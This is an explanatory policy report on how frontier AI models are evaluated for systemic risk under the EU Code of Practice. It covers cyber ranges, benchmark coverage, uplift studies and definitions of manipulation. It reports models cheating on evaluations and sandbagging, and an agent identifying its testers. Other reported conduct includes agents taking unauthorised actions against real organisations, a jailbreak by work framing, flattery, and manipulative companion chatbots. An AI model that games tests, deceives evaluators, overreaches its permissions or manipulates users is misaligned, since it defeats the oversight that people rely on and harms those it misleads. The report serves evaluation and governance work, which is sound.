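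High scores need checking too, because a model may have seen the answers in training or cheated. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can make a model look more capable at the intended task than it is, but getting around a test's rules may show a different ability that the provider should also worry about.

### Models that recognise a test

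A model may also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code's definition of deception covers a model that detects that it is being evaluated and underperforms, and Appendix 3.2 tells providers to minimise this risk.

There is good evidence that models can learn a lot about who is testing them. In April 2026 AISI described placing OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. This doesn't show that the agent would have behaved differently because of what it learned. Researchers are also studying how to detect deliberate underperformance. In December 2025 AISI published a comparison of ten detection methods using an auditing game, in which investigators look for a behaviour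 that others have hidden in a model.

If a model recognises that it is being tested, the effect on the evidence depends on whether the test measures capability or propensity. A hacking test still gives a useful score unless the model holds back. But in a test of whether the model tends to evade monitoring, recognition alone can invalidate the result, because a model that behaves well under observation may not do so elsewhere.

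Suppose a provider stages 300 independent opportunities for its model to evade monitoring, and the model takes none of them. The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of evasion would normally be about 1 per cent. If the model recognised 240 of them as tests, only the other 60 would be evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the bound would rise to about 5 per cent. The provider would also have to know which 60. Reading the model's written reasoning can help, but only if that reasoning reflects what drives its behaviour. The Code accepts written reasoning as evidence on the same condition.

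A provider that justifies release by claiming its model cannot do something dangerous has to show that the model performed at its full ability in the tests. The problem is smaller for a provider that assumes the model has the capability and builds safeguards to match, as OpenAI did in August when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. That provider still has to consider whether the model behaves the same way under those safeguards in real use as it did in testing.

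### A real case: the Zero Energy cyber range

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated computer network that a model has to attack without human help). The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike in earlier ranges, AISI did not deliberately leave a weak route for models to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

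*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. It also reported that the newer model's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor.

The test's internal validity is fairly good. AISI repeated the runs and accounted for the missing one, which an unrelated infrastructure fault had cut short. If the 12 runs are treated as independent, the 95 per cent lower bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is about 78 per cent. But AISI made a setup error that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. They had no login credentials, but according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI accepts that they effectively began as an attacker with an existing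 foothold would. The test therefore measured how well they could attack from inside, and is much weaker evidence of whether they could have got in. AISI plans to test starting with and without a foothold separately in the next version.

The test's external validity is weaker. All 12 runs attacked the same network, so the 78 per cent figure applies to Zero Energy and not to companies in general. The range had automated security controls but no security team to detect and respond to intruders. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search through. Internet access was off throughout, which made the test less realistic but safer. That was a reasonable choice, given that AISI had disclosed earlier in 2026 that agents in a routine cyber test took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and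 organisations.

Outsiders can examine the method in AISI's published technical report, but to reproduce the result they would need the range and the model versions AISI used, which had their cyber safeguards switched off. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

Switching the safeguards off was consistent with the Code, which tells providers to give evaluation teams access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because refusals would otherwise hide what the model can do. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", so it doesn't claim that they show the models' full ability.

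### What the result means for the legal duties

The result is most useful to the EU as evidence that the risk is specific to the most advanced models. AISI compared stronger and weaker models, as this condition calls for. AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have changed GPT-5.6 Sol's result, so the evidence would be stronger if the model had still failed with much higher time and token limits.

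AISI also considers that its test result supports a rating of Critical, OpenAI's tier, by the route that requires a complete attack on a hardened target. That seems right for everything after the initial break-in, but an attack that begins with a foothold is not quite "end-to-end", and "hardened" has no agreed measure. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the same model solved 39 per cent of the Hard challenges on a set of real software and hardware targets, but none of the Elite ones. A provider could therefore reach either conclusion about the tier, depending on whether it took "hardened" to mean Hard or Elite.

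The result doesn't show that releasing either model creates an unacceptable risk. It doesn't measure how many attackers would try, how often defenders would stop them or how much damage the attackers would do. The test also doesn't cover the public version's safeguards, which OpenAI's case for release depends on.

In the ransomware example, Zero Energy is most relevant to the two middle steps, gaining administrator rights and spreading to other machines. If a model raised the success rate of both steps from 50 to 100 per cent, the share of successful attacks would rise from 2 to 8 per cent and expected harm from €50 million to €200 million a year. But that would require every gang to have the model without its safeguards, and no defender to notice.

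### What each kind of test can establish

A cyber range is one of several kinds of test that a provider can use, and they support different claims.

| Kind of test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | The model can give correct answers in a field | Whether anyone could act on them |
| Task or cyber range | The model can do a job itself in that setting | Whether it could do so elsewhere, or against people who respond |
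| Red-teaming | A particular attack gets past a safeguard | How many other attacks would work |
| Human uplift study | The model changes what people achieve | Whether real attackers resemble the participants |

Question sets are cheap enough to run on every version of a model, although existing ones cover some risks much better than others. Tasks are closer to the harm but harder to score. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, AISI's earlier and easier range. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never finished but completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. With pass-or-fail scoring, it would have scored zero, and evaluators would have had no warning that later models might soon succeed.

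Labels such as "medium" and "hard" also don't reliably show how difficult tasks are for a model. GPT-6 Astra solved 30 per cent of Irregular's Medium challenges but 39 per cent of its Hard ones. If the provider's tier were "solves most Medium challenges", the model could stay below it while solving a larger share of the Hard ones.

Only an uplift study directly measures a model's effect on people. Testers should decide at random who gets the model, because volunteers who choose to use AI may also be more skilled or motivated. Some persuasion experiments use a similar design and measure people's beliefs as the outcome.

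Righetti's hypothetical study of pathogen synthesis, with its uplift of ten percentage points, shows how large such a study has to be. For safety, the participants would do a harmless task that needs similar laboratory skills. Suppose 5 per cent succeed without the model and 15 per cent with it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

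n ≈ 7.84 × [(0.05 × 0.95) + (0.15 × 0.85)] ÷ (0.15 − 0.05)² ≈ 137

The figure 7.84 comes from the chosen significance level and power. With 140 people in each group, 7 might succeed without the model and 21 with it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the uplift would then run from about 3 to 17 percentage points. This result would be good evidence that the model helps, but the top of the range is more than five times the bottom, and the estimated risk would vary with it.

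With 20 people in each group, the same success rates would mean one success without the model and three with it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would still occur about 60 per cent of the time. A provider could truthfully report "no statistically significant uplift" even though the study was too small to reliably detect an effect of this size. The AI Office should therefore ask for the confidence interval and the planned sample size as well as the conclusion.

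The comparison group needs as much thought as the sample size. If its members have only a search engine, the study measures how much AI helps beyond internet search. If they have last year's model, it measures how much more the new model helps, which is closer to the legal question of whether a risk is specific to the most advanced models. For the same model, a provider could correctly report a large effect from the first design and a small one from the second.

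Participants also need time to learn how to use the model well. A novice who gives up after three vague questions will make the model look harmless, just as a poor prompt does in an automated test. But if every participant receives expert coaching, the study may overstate what an unaided amateur could do. The Code's rule on matching the skill of the relevant misuser helps here because it obliges the provider to say which attacker the participants represent.

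Uplift studies are also slow compared with the pace of releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published its safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about eleven weeks later. A study that took three months to recruit, run and analyse would have produced its results after the model had a successor. A provider could instead run a large study alongside a cheaper automated test, then use the automated test to judge later versions. That would work only as long as higher scores on the automated test still meant more help for people, so the provider would have to repeat the human study from time to time to check.

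## What existing benchmarks cover, and what they leave out

Safety benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to compare, but a high score implies low systemic risk only if the benchmarks cover the risks the law names and the scores carry over to real use. A model could do perfectly on a test of social stereotypes and still help someone write ransomware. It could also refuse a harmful request in a test but comply when the same request appears inside a long email thread.

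### Sorting 194,955 questions

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) tested the first premise in *Bench-2-CoP*. They reviewed the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and picked five benchmarks from them. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of 2,500 expert-written questions. The largest of the six is MMLU, with 115,700 questions in 57 subjects, followed by BBQ, a social bias test with 58,492 questions.

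They then sorted every question under the Code's capabilities and propensities, using 13 capabilities and 9 propensities, while the final Code has 14 and 10. The extra capability is causing serious infringements of fundamental rights, and the Code also separates misalignment with human intent from misalignment with human values.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did the sorting. It was chosen from three models because its labels agreed most often with those of experts on a sample of 597 questions. Its Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

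| Capability or propensity | Questions | Average share of a benchmark's relevant questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to invent facts | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Lack of reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Handling images, audio and other media | 9,502 | 7.9% |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 | 0.9% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
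| Operating autonomously | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automating AI research | 0 | 0% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because a question can belong to several categories. Averaging across benchmarks stops MMLU from dominating the result.

Even the large question counts overstate how much the benchmarks cover. Most of the questions about invented facts are ordinary MMLU questions, on which any wrong answer counts as an invention. Most of the questions about media other than text only describe a picture or diagram in words.

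The check on the sorting is weak evidence about the rarest categories. The collection has 31 cyber questions, so a sample of 597 would contain 0.1 of them on average. Even if the experts found no question about self-replication in their sample, the true share could be as high as 0.5 per cent, or nearly 1,000 questions. The counts of zero are still believable, because exam questions are unlikely to test whether a model can copy itself.

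The study's choice of benchmarks matters more than its sorting errors. The review of company documents also found that OpenAI and Anthropic used tests listed under the name SecureBio, which are not among the six benchmarks in the study. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also commission specialised and often confidential tests. Their study therefore shows that a Model Report based only on these six benchmarks would contain almost nothing about weapons or hacking, but it doesn't show that nobody tests for these risks.

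Their totals for the four specified risks are less convincing. By their count, 88 per cent of the questions bear on harmful manipulation, compared with 1.7 per cent for CBRN, 0.8 per cent for cyber offence and 0.4 per cent for loss of control. The Code doesn't link its capabilities and propensities to particular risks, so the researchers had to make the links themselves, and they classed every question about invented facts or bias as relevant to manipulation. Only 642 questions, or 0.3 per cent, directly concern manipulation, persuasion or deception.

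### Tests published since 2025

Some of the empty categories now have tests. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) includes tasks that require a model to locate an agent's files, retrieve model weights, copy files to other computers and launch a copy. It also covers five aspects of evading monitoring, from noticing oversight to dismantling it. For cyber offence, an automated grader compiles the model's exploit code and runs it against the target program.

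*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that a useful chemical weapons benchmark would test whether a model can design a new toxic molecule or a workable way to make one, rather than whether it can describe a nerve agent. A tally like Bench-2-CoP's would count both kinds of question equally towards CBRN coverage.

### A letter grade for systemic risk

The Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard hosted by EuroSafeAI, covers all four specified risks. It grades 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*).

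Each model first receives an item in its original form, but this result doesn't count towards the grade because the model may have seen the item in training. The model then receives reworded versions, such as a paraphrase, a more casual or formal version, or a follow-up that tells it to reconsider its answer. Finally, it receives the request inside an invented work setting, with a system prompt (standing instructions for the model), background documents and some pressure to complete the task.

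In one published example, Llama 4 Maverick refused a plain request to build an AI system for gender-based propaganda. But it outlined one when the request came from a supposed political consultant, with meeting notes attached, and the system prompt described the model as a propaganda tool.

The second premise, that scores carry over to real use, looks weak given these results. On a 100-point scale where higher scores mean safer behaviour, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 72 on the original items but 52 in the work settings, while Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 86 to 91. The work settings are artificial, so neither score measures real use, but a provider could not have predicted a model's score in the work settings from its score on the original items.

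The dashboard can summarise the reworded and work-setting results in two ways. The average view includes all of them, while the worst-case view averages the model's lowest score on each item. The published figures are consistent with taking a simple average of the benchmarks within each risk, then of the four risks, and converting the result into one of fifteen letter bands, each about 6.7 points wide.

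For example, Anthropic's models have worst-case scores of 93.8, 52.6 and 73.4 on the three graded cyber benchmarks. These average 73.3, a B. Averaging that cyber score with the scores for CBRN (85.7), loss of control (75.4) and harmful manipulation (59.8) gives about 73.5, a B+.

The B+ doesn't show the 26-point difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring risks, or how unevenly the evidence is spread. Eleven tests contribute to the manipulation grade but only one to the loss-of-control grade. That test consists of forced-choice questions about the model's preferences on things like power and survival. Stated preferences are weak evidence of what a model would do with access to a company's servers, yet this test has as much weight in the overall grade as all eleven manipulation tests together.

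Rewording can also change what an item tests. A human reviewer compared 96 altered items with their originals and judged that 83 per cent still tested the same harm, but only 67 per cent of the manipulation items did.

Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge these limits and don't present the index as a certificate of safety or compliance, though readers may still take it as one. In a survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what a score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent.

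Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, propose reporting eight separate scores, each with a confidence interval. Under their rules, a system that takes unsafe actions in at least 20 per cent of cases gets the lowest safety band, however well it does elsewhere. They have not yet tested the framework in practice, and 20 per cent would be a very lenient limit for help with weapons. But this kind of rule prevents a good average from hiding a serious failure.

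### Capability scores and safeguard scores

The index's grades mostly reflect whether a model complies with harmful requests. The dashboard also shows results for WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, but leaves them out of the grade. Anthropic's models have an A- for CBRN safeguards and an F on WMDP, which measures capability. The F means that they answered most of the hazardous questions correctly in at least one version.

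Average scores can make a model look safer than it is. When testing for a dangerous capability, a provider needs to know the best the model can do, because an attacker can discard the failed attempts and keep the one that works. When testing a safeguard, the provider needs to know how it performs in the worst case, because an attacker can keep trying until one request gets through.

Suppose a model writes a working exploit in 20 per cent of attempts. In ten independent attempts, it has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once:

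1 − 0.80^10 ≈ 0.89

The chance of getting past a model's refusals grows with repeated attempts in the same way, as in the earlier calculation for Astra.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing results both with and without safeguards. The final *Code of Practice* similarly requires the Model Report to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have brought out the model's full abilities, a difference that a single combined score can't show.

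The index tries to combine the two with a slider. If s is the safety score, c is a general measure of capability out of 100, and w is the weight that the user gives to capability, the adjusted score is:

s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

With no weight on capability, a strong model with s = 80 and c = 60 leads a weak one with s = 50 and c = 20 by 80 to 50. With w = 0.5, the weak model leads by 63 to 57. Treating the same bad behaviour as more dangerous in a more capable model is reasonable, but c measures general ability, not skill at hacking or biology, and nothing in the data shows which weight is right.

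### One try, sixteen tries

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how far apart a model's ceiling, single-try score and consistent score can be, although it is not a safety benchmark. It has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. From those answers, the researchers estimated how often a model would be right at least once (the ceiling) or every time (the consistent score) in 16 tries at a family, four at each question.

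| Model | Right at least once in 16 tries | Right on a single try | Right in all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29 points behind when both must be right every time. A model that gets a question right five times out of six scores 83 per cent on a single try. But only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of those six answers exclude the wrong one, so its chance of four correct answers is 33 per cent.

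These rates don't predict everyday errors, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. They also measure correct answers, while a safeguard has to produce refusals. The same arithmetic applies to refusals, though, so a provider that reports only a single-try refusal rate leaves out the rate over repeated tries, which is the most relevant figure for a persistent attacker.

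Kelly and colleagues also found that roughly half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from variation between runs. A request that always gets past a safeguard is worse than one that occasionally does, because anyone can copy it. If a request works only occasionally, the attacker has to keep trying, which gives the provider a chance to notice.

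The Systemic Risk Index records only one score for each version of an item, so it can't show whether a model failed a version because it was harder to refuse or by chance. Models score 14 to 37 points lower on the worst-case view than on the average, but chance alone would cause some of that drop. If a model had an independent 90 per cent chance of refusing each of five versions that were equally hard to refuse, it would refuse all five only 59 per cent of the time.

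Worst-case scores can distinguish models with similar averages. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both average about 72, but their worst-case scores are 50 and 36.

### The "similarly safe or safer" exemption

In most of the Code, benchmarks are one optional method among several. They directly affect a provider's duties only in the rule on "similarly safe or safer" models. If a model has this status for a systemic risk, the provider doesn't have to bring in independent external evaluators to test it for that risk, or give outsiders free access for further tests after release. A similarly safe or safer model also doesn't need a published summary of its Model Report. The provider still has to run its own evaluations and justify the status to the AI Office.

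The comparison starts with a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025, or it has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
2. The provider knows enough about its design, behaviour and safeguards, which the Code assumes for the provider's own models.
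3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risk is unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three more:

1. The provider foresees no materially different risk scenario for it.
2. It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, both for general capabilities and for those specific to the risk. The Code allows a "negligible margin of error" and minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
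3. There are no known differences in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The provider must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and missing information.

Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, explains the purpose using Anthropic's large, medium and small models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company shows that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, most of the effort can go into Opus. This is a sensible use of scarce evaluators. Suppose the large model solves 80 of 200 hacking tasks and the small one solves 50. The small model's score is 15 percentage points lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 6 to 24 points, so it clearly meets the benchmark condition on this test.

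A successor of about the same strength is harder to judge. Suppose it solves 88 of the 200 tasks, 4 percentage points more than the reference model. If the provider treats the two results as independent samples, the 95 per cent interval is:

4 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 200 + 0.44 × 0.56 ÷ 200) × 100 ≈ 4 ± 9.7 points

The true difference could be anywhere from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 14. The provider might claim the exemption on the grounds that the increase is within the margin of error, but that rule would make the exemption easier to get with a worse test, because fewer tasks mean a wider interval.

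Since both models attempted the same tasks, the provider can estimate the difference more precisely by comparing them task by task. If the successor solved 14 tasks that the reference model failed, and failed 6 that the reference model solved, the interval narrows to 4 ± 4.3 points. That still includes a rise of about 8 points.

A fairer rule would make the provider state in advance the largest increase it considers immaterial, and grant the exemption only if the whole interval is below that limit. With a limit of 3 points, the successor would not qualify. The two models disagree on 10 per cent of tasks. If they had equal scores and the same rate of disagreement, the provider would need about 430 tasks to show that any increase was below 3 points.

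Some tolerance is necessary, because a new model that was only as capable as the model it was compared with would still have about a 99.9 per cent chance of scoring higher on at least one of ten independent benchmarks. But the size of the tolerance should come from the risk model. If 3 more points on the test meant that ransomware gangs got into 23 per cent of networks instead of 20, expected losses in the earlier example would rise from €50 million to €57.5 million a year. The Code doesn't specify whether that increase would be material.

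A benchmark also can't detect an increase once the reference model has reached the top of the scale. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, so no successor can score higher. Comparing only success rates on AISI's Zero Energy range would also fail to show that GPT-6.2 Astra was much faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra.

Benchmarks are more reliable as a reason for caution than as evidence that a model is safe. Under METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model is presumed to reach the CBRN tier if it performs about as well on biological benchmarks as models whose developers already treat them as possibly that dangerous. Better evidence, such as a laboratory study, can overturn the presumption. If a benchmark wrongly places a model in this tier, the provider wastes money on safeguards, whereas an error in the "similarly safe or safer" comparison removes outside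 scrutiny from a model that needed it.

A provider may struggle to find a suitable benchmark for loss of control. If it has no test of evading oversight, the better reading is that the exemption is unavailable, because the Code requires benchmarks that measure the capabilities specific to the risk. Otherwise, the provider could claim that both conditions hold because it has no test on which the new model scores higher and knows of no difference between the two models.

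## Harmful manipulation: what the term covers

How well existing tests cover harmful manipulation depends on what counts as manipulation. In the benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues sorted, 88 per cent of the questions are relevant on a broad reading and 0.3 per cent on a narrow one. A provider has to define the term before it can choose a test.

The *Code of Practice* describes harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The targets are large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and the means are persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The Code emphasises conversations with several exchanges and influence that people can't reasonably detect, but the term also covers cases with neither.

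### Model, aim and effect

Suppose a foreign government uses a model to run 10,000 fake social media accounts, which tell voters in one region that their polling stations have closed.

| Element of the definition | What it mainly describes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling | The model's contribution | The model does work that would otherwise need hundreds of staff |
| Persuasion, deception or personalised targeting | The model's abilities | It writes convincing false messages and adapts them to each reader |
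| Strategic | The user's aim | The government wants fewer people in that region to vote |
| Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | The user's choice of target | The accounts address the whole region |
| Distortion | The effect, and how it comes about | Voters believe something false |
| Behaviour or beliefs | The effect | Some voters stay at home |

Before release, a provider can test the model's abilities directly, but must guess at the aims of future users and can observe effects only on volunteers in an experiment.

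The Code's list of propensities includes a tendency to manipulate or deceive, so the strategy could also be the model's own, even though "enabling" suggests a human user. A provider therefore needs to know how well its model manipulates people when told to, and whether it does so unprompted. Google DeepMind (2026) measures these separately, as efficacy and propensity.

A change in either behaviour or beliefs meets this part of the definition, so a campaign that convinces two million people that an election was rigged qualifies even if none of them acts on it. The Code gives no figure for a "large" population, and it is unclear whether to count the people targeted or the people affected. A campaign might target only 500 journalists but reach millions of readers through them.

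### Honest persuasion, error and flattery

A chatbot that talks people out of a conspiracy theory with accurate evidence is also trying to change beliefs, possibly those of millions of people. Only the word "distortion" separates this from manipulation, and the Code does not define it. Philosophers have three main accounts of the difference, and each suggests its own test:

- If manipulation bypasses reason, its influence should weaken when people reflect. A tester could explain the technique to them, wait a day and ask them to decide again.
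- If manipulation is trickery, it should leave people with false beliefs, or make them give something far more weight than it deserves. A tester could compare their beliefs with the facts.
- If manipulation is pressure, people may go along with something they still think is a bad idea, because refusing has become unpleasant. A tester could ask what they would have done if refusing had cost them nothing.

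The chatbot that argues from evidence should pass all three tests. The polling-station campaign fails the trickery test but might pass the test for bypassing reason, since a voter who believes a plausible notice may be reasoning soundly from false information. The Code's list of means fits trickery best. Pressure isn't on the list, although a broad reading of "persuasion" could include it.

The Code's glossary defines deception as model behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others", which does not require intent. A model that gave everyone in one region the same wrong election date would meet this definition, even if the error was unintentional. But harmful manipulation must also be "strategic", so the better reading is that it excludes unintentional errors.

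Flattery is harder to classify. If training rewards answers that users like, a model may learn to praise poor business plans, and a popular model could mislead millions of people this way without anyone planning it. The case for calling it strategic is much stronger if the provider discovers the flattery and keeps it because flattered users come back more often. Even unplanned flattery may need assessment, because the Code's examples for the wider search for systemic risks include public mental health.

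### What Article 5 bans

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some manipulative practices. *Recital 29* explains that the ban applies to AI systems that materially distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm, for example to their health or finances. Their techniques include sounds or images that people can't consciously perceive, and deception that works even on people who are aware of it. The ban also covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of age, disability or a situation such as extreme poverty.

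The Article 5 ban can apply when a system harms a single person, whereas the Code covers manipulation of large populations and high-stakes decision-makers. But the ban covers a change in belief only if it affects behaviour.

The two also differ on intent. Under Article 5, either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour is enough, and nobody has to intend the harm. The recital makes some allowance for distortion caused by outside factors that a company could neither control nor reasonably foresee. It also allows for lawful medical treatment, such as psychotherapy, and ordinary lawful advertising.

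The consequences differ too. Article 5 bans companies from selling or using the systems it covers, but a signatory to the Code may release a model with manipulative capabilities if it can justify the remaining risk as acceptable.

### Four hard cases

A campaign assistant that sends three million voters only true statements, all favouring one party, would meet every element of the Code's definition except perhaps distortion. One-sidedness alone can't count as distortion, because the definition would then include every party leaflet.

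But true statements can mislead. If crime fell by 30 per cent over nine years and then rose by 10 per cent, it would still be 23 per cent below its original level. A voter who hears only about the rise may think that crime is worse than it was a decade ago. A tester could ask voters who had read the messages, and a similar group who had not, how crime now compares with its level a decade ago. If the readers' answers were less accurate, the messages would have distorted their beliefs, even though each message was true. Personalised messages make such errors harder to correct, because neighbours who see different messages can't easily compare them.

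A companion chatbot that responds to every goodbye with a plea to stay pressures its users, though they may believe nothing false and know exactly what it is doing. If the company designed it this way to keep people online, the behaviour is strategic, and five million users would surely be a large population. If each of them stayed ten extra minutes a day, the daily total would be more than 800,000 hours. The Code doesn't specify whether so many small effects add up to a systemic risk.

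Article 5 fits better if one of those users is a lonely fourteen-year-old who stops sleeping, because the recital mentions both age and harm that accumulates over time. Who should fix the problem depends on where the behaviour comes from. If the companion company instructed the model to plead, the company can remove the instruction. If the model pleads without being instructed to, its provider should assess that propensity.

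Suppose a fraudster uses a model to write a script for impersonating a finance minister and tricking a central bank official into releasing a payment. This is clearly strategic deception. The Code refers to "decision-makers" in the plural, but it would make little sense to exclude a scheme because it targets only one.

It is less clear who counts as "high-stakes". A clerk who can transfer EUR 20 million without a second signature holds no high office, but the clerk's decision can have large consequences. It seems better to judge by the consequences of a person's decisions than by rank, since a fraudster would choose a target the same way. A script aimed at one pensioner would fall outside the Code's definition, although Article 5 and criminal law might still apply to its use.

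The last case is accurate health advice that is meant to frighten people. Suppose a health agency warns that a habit doubles the risk of a rare disease, and the risk rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The warning is accurate, but if readers conclude that their risk is 1 in 10, it has distorted their beliefs. A frightening message to smokers could instead bring their estimates of their own risk closer to the truth.

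Someone who thinks manipulation means bypassing reason might object to both messages if fear stops people from thinking. The trickery test is more practical here because a tester can score people's estimates against known risks. The Code's definition makes no exception for good causes, so a message can count as manipulation even if the agency means well.

### What a measurable tier would need

A signatory can't leave these questions open, because it has to define measurable tiers for manipulation.

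Risk tiers are easier to define for hacking. METR's template Framework has a cyber tier for models that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Manipulation has no comparable unit of difficulty. An obvious candidate is the share of people who change their decision after a conversation with the model, but how much a given share matters depends on how many people the user can reach.

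In an election with 40 million votes and a margin of 200,000, a campaign would need to switch about 100,000 voters to overturn the result, because each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other. That would take about 2 million conversations with the model if it switches 5 people in 100, or 10 million if it switches 1 in 100. A provider can measure the switching rate in an experiment, at least roughly, but the number of conversations a campaign can hold depends on its money, its accounts and how quickly platforms remove those accounts. A tier set at 5 in 100 would therefore need a stated assumption about that number.

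The calculation is different for high-stakes decision-makers. If a script fools one official in ten and the attempts are independent, a fraudster who tries it on 20 officials has an 88 per cent chance of fooling at least one. A success rate that would be low for an election campaign could be very dangerous against officials, so a provider probably needs separate tiers for the two kinds of target.

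### Google's exploratory level

Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The April 2026 version (Google, 2026) still marks the level as "exploratory" because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage. A model reaches the level if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in particular high-stakes contexts, and if this is reasonably likely to add severe harm compared with a world without generative AI.

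Google's wording is narrower than the Code's. It requires a change in both beliefs and behaviour, so it might not cover the two million people who wrongly believe an election was rigged but do nothing about it. It also refers to interactions with the model. If voters only read posts from the 10,000 fake accounts and never reply, they have probably not interacted with the model, but the Code's definition clearly covers that campaign.

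The document doesn't attach figures to "systematically" or "substantially", or list the high-stakes contexts. Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may be approaching a level, and these may draw on test results, but the document doesn't give one for manipulation.

Google recommends the same security against model theft as for its weapons and cyber levels. It argues against stronger protection on the grounds that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. This argument is plausible for a gradual shift in public opinion, but much less convincing for a false report the night before an election or for the fraud against the central bank, where the harm could occur within hours.

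The 2026 version also introduced lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Manipulation has no tracked level, but neither does cyber, so the omission doesn't show that Google considers manipulation less important.

### OpenAI's preference for monitoring

In the first (beta) version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI treated persuasion as a core risk, tracking it on a scale from low to critical alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy (OpenAI). In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

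Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was not even on the list of risks OpenAI was still researching. The objection is fair, because a ban on political campaigning doesn't show how persuasive a model has become.

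OpenAI brought the risk back in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to meet its obligations under California's law and the EU Code. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour and leaves out beliefs, although its examples include campaigns to manipulate public opinion. It doesn't mention high-stakes decision-makers or personalised targeting, so it doesn't clearly cover the central bank fraud.

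The document also uses California's figures for deaths and damage as examples of severe harm, but those figures are little help in judging how severe a stolen election would be.

OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three specified risks, but says it is in the "early stages" of developing an approach to manipulation. It believes that monitoring after release can address many manipulation risks better than evaluating models before release. This view has some merit, because an influence operation may consist of thousands of individually harmless messages, and a provider can see the pattern only when real accounts start sending them.

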